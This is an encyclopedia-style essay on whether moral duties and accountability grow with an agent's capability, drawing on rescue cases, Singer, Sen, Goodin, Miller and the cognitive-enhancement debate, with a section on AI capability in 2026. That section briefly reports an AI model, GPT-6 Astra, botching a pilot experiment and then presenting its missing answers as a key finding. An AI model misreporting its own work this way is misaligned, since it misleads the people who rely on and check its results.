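# Do obligations grow with capability? Standards of moral accountability for very capable agents

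## Obligation, accountability and capability

Whether obligations grow with capability is a question in moral philosophy and law about agents who can do far more than the people around them. It has long applied to doctors, rich donors, governments and large companies, and now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One part of the question is whether the power to help brings duties that weaker agents do not have. The other is who may call the agent to account, which is difficult when those people understand less than the agent does.

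One case illustrates most of the difficulties. A bather is drowning sixty metres off a beach. A weak swimmer on the sand, who can just manage one length of a pool, sees this, and so does a lifeguard on duty. A company has also placed a machine on the coast to survey the seabed. It consists of cameras and fast motorised floats, which could reach everyone in trouble along forty kilometres of shore at once. The cameras have detected this bather and eleven others whom nobody on the beach can see. The weak swimmer, the lifeguard and the machine all do nothing, and twelve people drown.

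Most people would excuse the weak swimmer, because he would probably have been the thirteenth to drown if he had gone in. They would excuse him less readily if he had a phone in his hand and never called anyone. The dead bather's family can complain about the lifeguard, as can the council that pays her and, arguably, every parent who let a child into the water because her flag was up. Intuitions about the machine are much less certain. It could have saved the most people with the least sacrifice, but nobody had given it that job, and a grieving family would not know whether to complain to the machine, to the company or to nobody. The families of the other eleven are in the oddest position, because neither person on the beach could have helped them. No one wronged them unless the machine or its owner owed them a rescue.

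### What an agent owes

An obligation is something an agent must do, and failing to do it without an excuse is wrong. A lifeguard who gets a cramp while swimming out to rescue someone had an obligation and has an excuse for not meeting it. A weak swimmer who stays on the sand needs no excuse, because he was never obliged to swim, only to shout or phone for help.

Beneficence means acting for the good of others, including strangers. Nearly every moral view requires some beneficence, but views differ in how much they require an agent to give up, which is usually called their demandingness. Demandingness applies to the whole view, not to a single rescue. In the philosopher Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond, the rescuer may only get muddy shoes, but following a rule to carry out every rescue of that sort could take up the rescuer's whole life.

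Supererogation is doing good beyond what duty requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the idea to Roman Catholic thought, where Lutherans and Calvinists attacked it fiercely, and dates the secular debate only from 1958, when the philosopher J. O. Urmson published "Saints and Heroes". A scheme that classes every act as required, forbidden or merely permissible has no suitable category for heroism. The Seven Pillars Institute, an ethics organisation, discusses a man who survived a plane crash and, in the water, passed his life-lines to other people. Nobody condemns the other survivors for keeping theirs, so he had no duty to do it. But calling his act merely permissible leaves out what was good about it.

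The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Supererogation* (2013) includes minor favours, along with heroic self-sacrifice and very generous charity, among the examples of supererogation that philosophers sometimes give. Holding a door for a stranger takes almost no effort, and it is still a kindness that nobody owes. So being easy does not by itself make a good act a duty. Anyone who argues that the machine had to act because acting was easy must also appeal to what the bathers stood to lose.

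How far capability raises obligation depends a good deal on whether some good acts go beyond duty. If none do, an agent that becomes able to do more good seems to owe more, unless something else sets a limit. If some do, the limit of duty seems to move with the agent. Swimming sixty metres through surf to rescue someone would be heroic for a weak swimmer but routine for a lifeguard.

This applies only to moral agents, which are beings that can act for moral reasons and so can have obligations. Being capable doesn't prove that something is a moral agent. A sea wall protects more people in one winter than a lifeguard does in a career, but it has no obligations. The machine on the coast may be more like the wall than the lifeguard, even if its cameras reliably detect people in trouble. If so, any obligation belongs to the people who own and run it.

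### Answering for it

Having an obligation is different from being accountable for it. Accountability means being answerable to others for one's conduct, and open to blame or sanction if it falls short. It therefore requires another party with the standing to ask, and scholars of public institutions describe it as a relation between an actor and a forum. An obligation can exist without such a party. If a lifeguard was alone on the beach, looked away, and later swore that she had seen nothing, she did wrong, but nobody can hold her accountable. A lifeguard who did everything right is still accountable, and has to write the report and sit through the inquiry.

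The worry with very capable agents is that they will have heavy obligations but little accountability. For example, the only record of the eleven unseen bathers may be in the machine's logs, which the company holds.

The word "responsible" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A lifeguard is responsible for the water between the flags in the sense that watching it is her task. If a swimmer drowns there, whoever is to blame is responsible for the death. Often the same person is responsible in both senses, but not always. Suppose the swimmer drowned while the lifeguard was giving chest compressions to a man with a heart attack. Watching the water was still her task, but she is not to blame for the drowning. A teenager who burned the beach's life-ring on a bonfire the night before shares the blame, even though he had no rescue task.

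Being able to help is a good reason to give someone a task, but by itself a poor reason to blame them. The fact that a machine could have saved people supports blame only if somebody had a duty to use it that way and knew or should have known about the danger.

### Kinds of capability

Capability here means what an agent can bring about, given its knowledge, skill, speed, resources and position. An agent can have some of these without the others, and they affect its duties in different ways.

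Knowledge often determines whether an agent has a duty. A drowning person can be very quiet, so the weak swimmer might honestly mistake him for someone floating on his back. The lifeguard has no such excuse, because she knows how to tell the two apart. Knowledge can also ground a duty when the agent has nothing else to offer, since someone who sees the danger but cannot swim can still raise the alarm. Skill matters more for what an agent should attempt. A clumsy rescue may leave two casualties instead of one, so it is better for the weak swimmer to throw something that floats and for the lifeguard to go in.

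Speed has its own effects on accountability. People make allowances for bad split-second decisions because there was no time to think. An agent that can compare every route to the bather before the lifeguard has stood up cannot claim that allowance. Speed also prevents other people from stepping in. If the floats set off on the wrong course, nobody on the sand can correct them in time, so more of the care has to come beforehand, from whoever set up the machine.

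Resources are things like money, boats and computing power. An owner can hand them over, which is rarely true of skill, so someone who owns a boat but cannot steer it may meet a duty by lending it. Resources are also limited, since a boat in use at one end of a beach is unavailable at the other. Even a very rich agent can therefore truthfully answer a complaint by showing that its resources were in use elsewhere.

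An agent's position is its physical and social situation, which is partly a matter of luck. Whoever happens to be nearest may be the only one able to help, and then the duty cannot pass to anyone else. Position also includes the roles people accept. The lifeguard took the job, and parents watched their children less closely because she had taken it. An Olympic swimmer sunbathing beside her chair may have more skill than she does and still, plausibly, owe less. The machine has more knowledge, speed and resources than anyone on the beach but has accepted no such role, which is a large part of why intuitions about it are unstable.

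### Three claims about the capable

People who say that the capable "owe more" could mean that the capable have more duties, that their duties demand more of them, or that others should judge them more strictly for the same act. An argument for one of these claims is not by itself an argument for the others.

The claim that more capable agents have more duties is about how many duties they have and how far those duties reach. If being able to rescue someone with little sacrifice creates a duty to do so, the lifeguard had one such duty and the machine (or its owner) had twelve.

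The claim about the burden on the agent is a separate one, and in this case it gets the order backwards. The weak swimmer might have died attempting the rescue, while the lifeguard would have spent some effort and the machine some battery charge. Capability usually makes each single rescue less burdensome. The burden on a capable person grows when the rescues pile up, because she has only so many hours, and a lifeguard who had to stay until nobody on any beach was at risk would have no time for anything else. A fleet of floats that can carry out twelve rescues at once hardly faces that problem. If the burden on the agent is what limits duties, it limits the machine's duties very little.

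Judging an agent more strictly means holding it to a higher standard, not giving it more duties. Suppose a weak swimmer and a lifeguard each throw a life-ring, and both rings land five metres short. Most people would thank the weak swimmer for trying and want to know what went wrong with the lifeguard's throw. An agent can also have more duties without being judged more strictly. A millionaire who cannot swim may well have more duties than his neighbours, such as helping to pay for the lifeboat, but people would forgive him for a bad throw as readily as they would forgive his neighbours.

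Another possibility is that obligations do not grow with capability. Perhaps everyone is under the same rule, to rescue people when they can do so without unreasonable risk or sacrifice, and the rule simply applies to the lifeguard more often. This view is attractive because it removes the complaint that capable people are unfairly singled out. It explains the lifeguard's extra duties well, but has more trouble explaining why her bad throw seems worse than the weak swimmer's. One reply is that the two failures only look alike, since the lifeguard could have thrown better and the weak swimmer could not. That seems right but probably incomplete, because the lifeguard had also told people they could rely on her.

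### The gap in December 2026

The machine on the coast is invented, but similar gaps in capability between AI and people now exist, though they are uneven. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, credits the discovery to work with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest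 simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AI models did less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

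Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this profile "jagged", meaning expert at many tasks and well behind people in parts of others. It makes any overall ranking of agents by capability a bad guide to what they owe. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an account in which the proof took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance, so the capability belonged to a mathematician and a model together. The weak spots can also matter for duty. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. GPT-6 Astra could run the experiment but did not recognise that it had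 gone wrong, and Epoch's staff still have to check and fix such work. They did drop one task from the test, making basic charts, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model gets it right on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

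## How being able to help creates a duty to help

Ability can bear on a duty to help in three ways. It can be a condition of the duty, so that someone who cannot swim sixty metres has no duty to swim that far to save a drowning bather. It can be a ground of the duty, so that part of the reason a person must save the bather is that they can. It can also determine who should act. If several people on the beach could go in, perhaps the strongest swimmer should. People who argue that more capable agents owe more often start from the claim that ability is a condition, which almost everyone accepts, and conclude that it is a ground, which needs a separate argument.

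### What "ought implies can" leaves open

Philosophers usually state the condition as "ought implies can", a principle they associate with Immanuel Kant. If an agent ought to do something, then the agent can do it, so an agent who cannot do it has no duty to. This logic does not depend on what experiments find about how ordinary people use the two words. The principle does not imply that an agent who can do something has a duty to do it. Inferring a duty from an ability alone is like concluding that every swimmer is a lifeguard because every lifeguard can swim.

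The principle also depends on the meaning of "can", which is not always clear. A lifeguard who freezes in panic has the strength and skill for the rescue but may be unable to use them. A nurse who does not know the code to a locked drug cabinet can press any four digits on the keypad, but it is unclear whether she can open the door. Ability also varies between the parts of one job, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in Epoch's October test.

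Timing also matters, because people can make themselves unable to help. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, discusses a rescuer who has time to save only one of two people. Once he sets off for one, he cannot save the other, and Miller thinks he does the other no wrong. If he had instead handcuffed himself to a tree to avoid the swim, the person he could not reach would have a complaint about how he became unable to help.

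People can also acquire the ability to help. The philosopher Maurice Cranston argued that social security and paid holidays were not human rights, because governments in countries with hardly any industry could not reasonably provide them for millions of people. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replies that this misapplies the principle that "ought implies can", and that a claim nobody can meet yet is a reason to build institutions that could. So an agent's duties seem to depend partly on abilities that it gave up or could still acquire. The principle doesn't settle how much an agent must do to become more able.

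### Power as a reason to act

Many theories of justice explain duties by mutual benefit. Each person accepts limits because everyone gains from the arrangement. Such theories have trouble with very unequal parties. An agent that gains nothing from the cooperation of weaker ones has little reason to join the arrangement, and if duties come only from joining, it owes them little. Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, defends a different source of duty, which he calls the obligation of effective power. If someone has the power to make a change and can see that it will reduce injustice, that is a strong argument for making it, whether or not she profits.

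Sen finds this idea in the Buddha's teaching in the *Sutta Nipata* that humans have responsibilities towards animals because humans are so much more powerful. The Buddha compares this to a mother's responsibility for her child, which he bases on her ability to do things for the child that it cannot do for itself, not on her having given birth.

The comparison supports less than it seems to. A stranger who finds a baby alone on a railway platform has, for the moment, as much power over its life as a mother would. He must surely pick it up and look for help, but few people would say that he must raise it. Power explains the duty to respond, but a duty to go on caring for years seems to need something more, such as parenthood or an agreement. Sen allows that the tie of birth has a place in other arguments.

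Sen is best known for using capability, meaning what a person is able to do or be, to measure how well off people are. In the lecture he adds that capability is a kind of power and therefore also matters for what people owe. He contrasts it with happiness, which creates no obligations. For example, owning a boat might increase what someone owes their neighbours, but being cheerful would not.

Sen derives a fairly modest duty. In the human rights article he says that people who are able to help must seriously consider helping, but need not always help, because there are more good deeds than anyone could carry out. They should ask how important the threatened right is, how much difference they can make alone or with others, and what other people can be expected to do. They may then decide that something else comes first, but they cannot dismiss the matter as none of their business. In the case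 of the drowning bather, reasonable consideration takes the lifeguard about a second and can plausibly lead only to the decision to help. In less clear cases Sen's view leaves a lot to the agent's own judgement, which is a weakness if the agent is powerful and nobody can check its reasoning.

Sen's main illustration is the murder of Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, in 1964. As he tells it, many people watched from their apartments and did nothing. He counts three wrongs. Genovese lost her life and her right to be safe from assault. The murderer broke what Kant called a perfect obligation, an exact duty that he owed her. The neighbours broke an imperfect obligation, a less exact duty to consider seriously what help they could reasonably give.

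The distinction is useful, but the story is largely wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked the trial transcripts and other records and found no support for the famous account that 38 people watched and did nothing. Three eyewitnesses at the trial had seen Genovese with her attacker. None of them reported seeing the stabbing, and one shouted and scared the man off. The fatal attack came later, in a stairwell that none of the three could see into. A prosecutor in the case said that another neighbour called the police and ran to Genovese's side after hearing of the attack by telephone. He also said that two witnesses were left out of the trial because their conduct was so bad that it might have distracted the jury, so some neighbours may deserve Sen's criticism. But most had much less effective power than the famous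 account implies, because they had seen only a few moments of something unclear, and the man who shouted saw the attacker run away.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that when one person's interests are vulnerable to another's choices, the second person has a special responsibility to protect those interests. The more she can affect them, the greater her responsibility. Goodin thinks vulnerability explains special duties better than the common assumption that people owe them only to those they have agreed to look after, since parents owe a great deal to their children, who never made a contract with anyone. If he is right, people have similar duties to strangers, foreigners and future generations, who can also be vulnerable to their choices.

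Vulnerability in this sense is always to somebody in particular. A bather depends heavily on the one lifeguard watching him and hardly at all on one asleep in the next town. If ten good swimmers are watching, he depends less on each of them, and Goodin gives the group a responsibility to organise the help. This approach could make dependence look acceptable as long as the strong are kind. The only employer in a valley, for example, could treat his workers well and still have far too much power over them. Goodin answers that some kinds of vulnerability should be reduced, and that in those cases it is not enough to protect people while leaving them dependent.

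Hans Jonas, who was concerned with technology more than with rescue, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that earlier moral thinkers could assume that actions had a short reach. Modern technology gave people power over the natural world and over people not yet born, and so made them responsible for both. Like the Buddha, he used the parent and the newborn child as a model, because the child can give nothing back. But Jonas was worried about power already in use. An industrial society affects the future whether or not anyone decides that it should, so its first duty is to guard what its own activity puts at risk. Jonas also inferred a duty to find out, since people's knowledge has to keep up with the reach of their actions, and he held that when forecasts conflict the worse one should count for more. His argument applies well to a company that runs power stations, but it gives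 little reason to think that an Olympic swimmer dozing on the beach has a duty to help, because her ability threatens nobody.

None of these arguments makes power enough by itself. Stephanie Collins works out what else the duty needs in *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?*, which opens with the line from the Spider-Man comics about great power and great responsibility. On her account an agent has a duty to assist when four conditions hold:

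- someone has an important interest that is unfulfilled;
- the agent can do something that is likely enough to fulfil it;
- doing it would not cost too much;
- the agent could do much the same in similar circumstances.

How likely help must be to succeed before someone has a duty to give it depends on the stakes. If an asteroid is about to kill everyone and one person has a rocket, she may have a duty to fire it even if it will probably miss. The burdens of helping include those on the person in need, such as a concussion during the rescue, and benefits to either person offset these burdens.

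Collins calls an agent who meets these four conditions well-placed. An agent is best-placed if, in addition, nobody else could help with less burden. A best-placed agent has a stronger duty because a helper who is only well-placed may take the place of a better one. If a weak swimmer goes in first and the lifeguard holds back, the bather loses the better rescue. Both have a reason to act because they are able to help, but the lifeguard's reason is stronger because she is better placed.

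### Choosing who acts

When everyone has some reason to help, each person can wait for the others. In a 2001 article, Miller proposed several principles for settling who should act. One of them, the capacity principle, gives the duty to remedy a harm to whoever is best able to remedy it. If someone is drowning off a beach, the duty falls on the strongest swimmer there, which seems right.

Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, reports that Miller himself saw a difficulty with "best able", which mixes effectiveness with the burden on the helper. The strongest swimmer may be terrified of deep water, while someone slightly slower would hardly mind going in. Miller thinks we must weigh effectiveness against burden before deciding whose capacity is greatest. Ballivian disagrees. He says capacity is just ability plus opportunity, so fear reduces it only if the swimmer might freeze. He imagines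 two people equally likely to save a child, one in a swimsuit and the other in work clothes that the sea will ruin, and judges their obligations equally strong.

Ballivian seems right that ruined clothes do not make anyone less able to help, and that neither person could rightly walk away if the other were absent. But both are present, and only one is needed. It would be odd to send in the one whose clothes will be ruined, or to toss a coin. A small loss matters little to whether a person has a duty to rescue, but it can still determine which of two equally good rescuers should go.

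The capacity principle has rivals, which assign the duty to whoever caused the harm, whoever benefited from it, or whoever has a tie to the victim. These rivals are better at settling who should deal with the consequences of an emergency, though the capacity principle is good at settling who should act during one. Suppose the current carrying the bather out comes from a channel that a dredging firm dug in the bay. A hotel has made a lot of money from the yachts that the deeper water attracts. The bather's brother is on the sand and cannot swim, and the Olympic swimmer is lying next to him. The swimmer should go in without waiting for the firm, even though the firm caused the current. Afterward, somebody has to pay the hospital and fill in the channel, and that should be the firm, since the swimmer has no more reason to pay than anyone else. If the firm is bankrupt, the hotel is a better candidate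 than a passer-by, though a less obvious one than the firm, since it did nothing wrong and may never have asked for the channel. The brother may owe weeks of care that no stranger owes.

Deciding who should help is harder when a harm develops slowly, because there is time to ask who caused it. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, accepts the reasoning behind "polluter pays": people should answer for their effects on others, and charging them discourages pollution. But many past emitters of greenhouse gases are dead, so their descendants would have to pay. He turns instead to the slogan "From each according to his abilities, to each according to his needs". Societies with endemic poverty would not have to cut their emissions, and could increase them where growth out of poverty requires it. The other societies would make cuts that cost each of them the same amount per person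 in lost economic growth. Under this proposal, ability determines which countries must contribute, but the most capable country does not have to do everything.

In his wider theory, Miller counts all of these links to the victim and gives the duty to whoever has the strongest. Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that states that caused suffering and are to blame for it may then escape the duty to put it right. One could reply that the capable state should help first and bill the guilty one later, which works when a court can enforce payment. But Brooks points out that no international mechanism ensures that states with the duty help or that guilty states answer for what they did, so in practice the capable state may pay and never recover the money.

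Perhaps for this reason, people who argue for large continuing duties rarely rely on capacity alone. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) builds on Miller's theory to argue that rich people must help end poverty and environmental damage, both because they are able to and because they have a special relationship to the problem. Different sources of duty can also add up. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, lists many, including causing harm and being able to help. A dredging firm with its own rescue boat would have a duty on both counts.

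### Whether this is unfair to the able

Suppose the Olympic swimmer got up at five every morning for ten years to train, while the man on the next towel had the same natural gifts but stayed in bed. Now only she has to attempt the rescue. This seems to penalize effort, and someone might say that it punishes her for her talent.

The duty to rescue does not punish the swimmer, since she has done nothing wrong, but she can still complain that it is unfair. The best answer is that others can share the burden even if she has to do the swimming. The man cannot swim for her, but he can mind her children, call the ambulance and help to replace whatever she loses in the sea. Miller's view of rescue supports this sharing. He thinks that when several people could help, the duty belongs to all of them together until a fair procedure divides it, and each then owes a share as a matter of justice. If some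 fail to do their share, the others have a reason, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, to do more than theirs. None of this excuses the swimmer from acting while the bather is drowning. Miller even thinks that a non-swimmer could rightly threaten to throw a reluctant swimmer's expensive camera into the sea.

The other worry is that duties attached to ability discourage people from becoming able. The risk is probably smaller when the ability has other uses. Swimming is useful and fun, so few parents would probably cancel lessons to spare their children a duty to rescue. People are more likely to be put off a first-aid course, because helping strangers is a large part of its point. The risk is greatest for knowledge, since it is often easy to avoid. For example, a company that expects to owe a rescue to every bather its cameras detect can point the cameras away from bathers.

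Someone who deliberately looks away to avoid having to help is like someone who handcuffs himself to a tree for the same purpose. The comparison doesn't fit a company that simply never bought cameras, unless its own activity endangers bathers, in which case Jonas's duty to find out applies. Outside such cases, the sensible remedy is to make helping less burdensome by paying rescuers' expenses and not blaming them for honest mistakes. The worry about incentives is a good reason to share the burden of helping, but a weak reason to let a capable person walk past someone she could easily save.

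### Surgeons who could take a pill

The debate about cognitive enhancement (the use of drugs or other techniques to improve the minds of healthy people) is the closest thing to a study of an agent whose ability rises. In *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?*, Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber distinguish the possibility that some professionals might have a responsibility to enhance themselves from the possibility that they might acquire more responsibilities after doing so.

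Vincent (2011), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Responsibility*, describes a long and risky operation that succeeds about 30% of the time for most surgeons and about 50% for a few very skilled ones. An average surgeon could take a drug that has no bad side effects, keeps her alert, and could raise her success rate to 50%. Vincent asks whether she should take it, and asks the reader to imagine being the parent of the child having the operation. If the surgeon refused the drug and the operation failed, the parent might well think her negligent or even reckless.

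Out of 100 operations by an average surgeon, 70 fail without the drug and 50 fail with it. Assuming that the drug never spoils an operation that would have gone well, it would prevent 20 of those 70 failures. So if this child's operation fails without the drug, the chance that the drug would have made the difference is only about two in seven. If the surgeon does wrong by refusing, it is because she exposes the patient to a needless risk, which she does even when the operation succeeds.

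Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014), in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, think that a duty to take cognitive-enhancing drugs could arise, but only under narrow conditions. The drug would have to be relatively safe and effective, and the person would have to be in a job, such as surgery or flying, where other people's lives are directly at risk. They have in mind emergencies in which nothing less invasive would work as well, so a tired surgeon who can take a nap or hand over to a rested colleague has no duty to take a drug. These conditions did not hold when they wrote, because nobody had shown that the drugs reduced fatal mistakes and the long-term risks were unclear. They also cite a legal analysis in which Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen concluded that surgeons in England and Wales had no legal duty to take the drugs.

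They argue by comparison because they expect judges to reason that way. Surgeons had no duty to wash their hands in carbolic acid when it was new and little tested, but they acquired one once it was cheap and known to work. Society already expects some people, for other people's sake, to take drugs that act on the brain. Drivers with epilepsy, for example, must control their seizures if they want to drive. In 2009 the health authority in Queensland, Australia, suggested that surgeons could use up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, about five or six cups of coffee, to counter fatigue. It preferred caffeine to the stimulant modafinil because caffeine was cheaper and easier to get.

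The comparison with drivers is weaker than it looks, because an epileptic driver without medication brings a new danger onto the road and can avoid it by taking the bus, whereas an average surgeon may be the patient's best hope. If one of the 50% surgeons is free, though, she should probably refer the patient before anyone discusses pills, because she is only well-placed to help and her colleague is best-placed. The carbolic acid comparison better supports the general point that a new technique can create a new duty although, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues admit, washing hands is much less invasive than altering the brain. In all of these cases the duty depends largely on the person's role, and we would not expect a bookseller, for example, to take modafinil in case a customer collapses.

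Whether an enhanced surgeon is also more to blame when she fails is a separate question. People usually accept that reduced mental capacity reduces responsibility, as in young children. Vincent (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Increased Responsibility*, asks whether unusually high capacity likewise increases responsibility, making people "hyper-responsible". In support, she notes that adults tell a gifted child who disappoints them that they expected more, and that people who get more training often acquire new responsibilities. She also cites the legal scholar Stephen Morse, who argues that people with hypomania, a mild form of mania, may sometimes be more responsible than others because they think more clearly.

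These examples do not settle whether responsibility grows with capacity. Disappointment in a gifted child may be regret about wasted promise, and training usually comes with a new job, which could itself explain the new responsibilities. Responsibility may rise only up to a threshold, so that anyone who understands and can control what she is doing is fully responsible, and being cleverer adds nothing. An enhanced surgeon would then have fewer excuses without being a more responsible agent. If she leaves a swab in the patient in the ninth hour, she cannot plead exhaustion. But half of her attempts at Vincent's operation would still fail, so a failure alone would not be evidence that she did anything wrong.

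This also avoids an awkward result. If only surgeons who took the drug had to meet a higher standard, a surgeon worried about her reputation would be safest not taking it. Negligence law has its own rule for people with unusual skill, but in morals it seems fairer to judge each surgeon by the choice she made. If she refused a safe drug because she couldn't be bothered, and then nodded off, she has little excuse. Fear of what the drug would do to her brain is a much better reason, and in 2014, when researchers knew little about the long-term effects, it would have been a good one.

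## How much an agent who can help far more may be required to do

Nearly everyone accepts a duty to carry out one easy rescue. The dispute is about agents who could carry out thousands.

### Singer's argument

In November 1971 about nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, and governments and donors had so far given about £65 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were doing wrong by not giving far more. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

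1. It is bad for people to suffer and die for lack of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering with money they would otherwise spend on things they do not need, such as clothes bought to look well dressed.
4. So they ought to give that money away, and it is wrong to keep it.

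The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. In its strong version, people must prevent something bad unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. That sacrifice could be a loss to the agent, but it could also be causing something equally bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to bring about an equally important good. In the weak version, which Singer calls moderate, people must prevent something very bad unless they would have to sacrifice something morally significant.

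Suppose a violinist could save a stranger's life by selling the instrument she has played since childhood. The strong version requires her to sell it, because a violin matters less than a life, while the weak version might let her keep it if her playing is morally significant. The strong version would require people to give until one more gift caused them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees.

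Both versions require a passer-by to rescue the child in Singer's shallow pond case, because wading in sacrifices nothing morally significant, so the case doesn't show which version is correct. Singer thinks the strong version is correct, but argues that even the weak one would end most spending on trivia.

Neither version takes distance into account. Distance once mattered in practice, since a donor in London could hardly know what a camp in Bengal needed. Singer thinks that fast communication and transport, along with expert observers on the spot, have removed most of that excuse. People's duties therefore grew under the same principle, because they could now help people farther away.

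Singer recognises a limit on giving, based on the donor's continued ability to help rather than the donor's comfort. People who wear themselves out become less useful to others. Similarly, a country that gave away 40% of its national product might damage its economy so badly that 25% of the undamaged product would have been worth more. The economy would have to end up more than 37.5% smaller for that to happen, so a rich country could give a great deal before reaching the limit. Individuals reach it much sooner, through exhaustion. Even so, Singer concludes that people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and treats this conclusion as a criticism of ordinary standards.

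### The objection that this asks too much

Many philosophers object that morality cannot take over a person's whole life. Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, borrows Tim Mulgan's example of Affluent, who has already given a good deal to charity and buys expensive theatre tickets instead of giving more. It seems harsh to call that wrong. The usual target of this objection is consequentialism, the view that people should always do whatever has the best results. Singer's principle is a little narrower, since it only requires people to prevent bad things, but in a world with so much suffering the difference is small.

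Bernard Williams based his version of the complaint on integrity, roughly a person's commitment to the projects that make her life her own. Consequentialism requires her to drop those projects whenever other people's interests outweigh them. The violinist could keep playing only as long as she couldn't do more good by spending her evenings another way. This seems troubling even if she rarely has to stop, because her commitment to music would always depend on that comparison.

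Samuel Scheffler proposed a more exact remedy. An agent may multiply the weight of her own interests by some number, M, and then do whatever has the best weighted outcome. If M is 10 and helping would lower her well-being by 3 units, she may refuse unless other people would gain more than 30. She may also ignore the multiplier and help anyway, which leaves room for supererogation.

Shelly Kagan objected that the same calculation would let her harm people. With M at 10, she could take 25 units of well-being from someone else to gain 3. Few people who defend Affluent's theatre tickets want to permit that. Williams's argument faces a similar objection, since nobody thinks an heir may kill a rich uncle because the inheritance would pay for his life's work. The ban on harm must rest on something other than the size of the agent's sacrifice, because obeying it can require a person to give up everything.

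Sobel asks who loses when morality requires less. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Some would object that requiring Joe to give up a kidney is too demanding. But if he may keep it, Sally dies, and she loses more than he would have. If only the size of the loss mattered, Sally would have the stronger complaint. People who side with Joe must already believe that the losses a moral view requires matter more than the losses it allows.

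A defender of the demandingness objection could say that the real trouble is that duty allows no rest. Sobel imagines a weekend when morality demands less, and points out that people in need are still in need at the weekend. He still holds this position in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, and adds that defenders of the objection have to explain which costs count as especially demanding.

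None of this shows that Joe must give up the kidney. Someone can hold that Joe's body is his own to give, which is a good reason for letting him refuse. But that reason depends on whose kidney it is, so it would apply even if losing one hardly affected him. When greater capability makes helping easier for an agent, it weakens a defence based on the size of the sacrifice but not one based on what belongs to the agent.

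### When small demands add up

Most people will never be asked for a kidney, but they could be asked for an endless series of small gifts, each hard to refuse.

Garrett Cullity's 2004 book on the duties of affluent people distinguishes two ways to judge how much they must give. An iterative approach treats each person in need as if they were the first, while an aggregative approach also counts what the donor has already given. Suppose a donor has made fifty gifts of £100, each of which saved a life, and could now save a fifty-first. She would ask whether £100 is too much to pay for that life on the iterative approach, and whether £5,100 is too much to have paid in all on the aggregative approach.

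Cullity makes a strong case for the iterative approach before rejecting it. The fifty-first person needs help as badly as the first did, and the donor's help to fifty others does nothing for him. The approach leads to what Cullity calls the Extreme Demand, which is that people must keep giving time and money until aid agencies have no more lives to save, or until one more contribution would by itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse refusing.

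Cullity thinks the Extreme Demand defeats itself. Part of the reason to save a drowning man is that he will get back to his friends and projects. Under the Extreme Demand, a life centred on friends and projects is wrong, because he should be living for others. But nobody has a duty to help someone get what it would be wrong for him to have, just as nobody should fix a gangster's jammed gun. So if the Extreme Demand were true, much of the reason for saving the man would disappear, even though the argument for the demand starts from the duty to save him.

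Brand-Ballard argues in *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, a review of the book of the same name, that the comparison with the gangster is the weak point. Suppose a man drops a bag of diamonds in a river, some of which he owns and some of which he stole. His claim to the ones he owns is still a reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft outweighs it. Likewise, a drowning man who should have done more for charity keeps some claim to rescue, and leaving him to drown would not make anybody more generous. This seems right, and it means the Extreme Demand does not refute itself.

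Cullity would let people pursue any good, such as friendship, that is so important that others would have a duty to help them keep it. His chapter *Requirement* (2004) calls this view demanding, because it still rules out some personal spending, but not puritanical. It might allow an evening at the theatre with an old friend, but probably not a third winter coat. In *The Rules of Rescue*, the philosopher Theron Pummer also thinks people may sometimes refuse to help, because the duty to help can give way to reasons of personal sacrifice and autonomy. He thinks these reasons get stronger the more a person sacrifices by helping over a lifetime.

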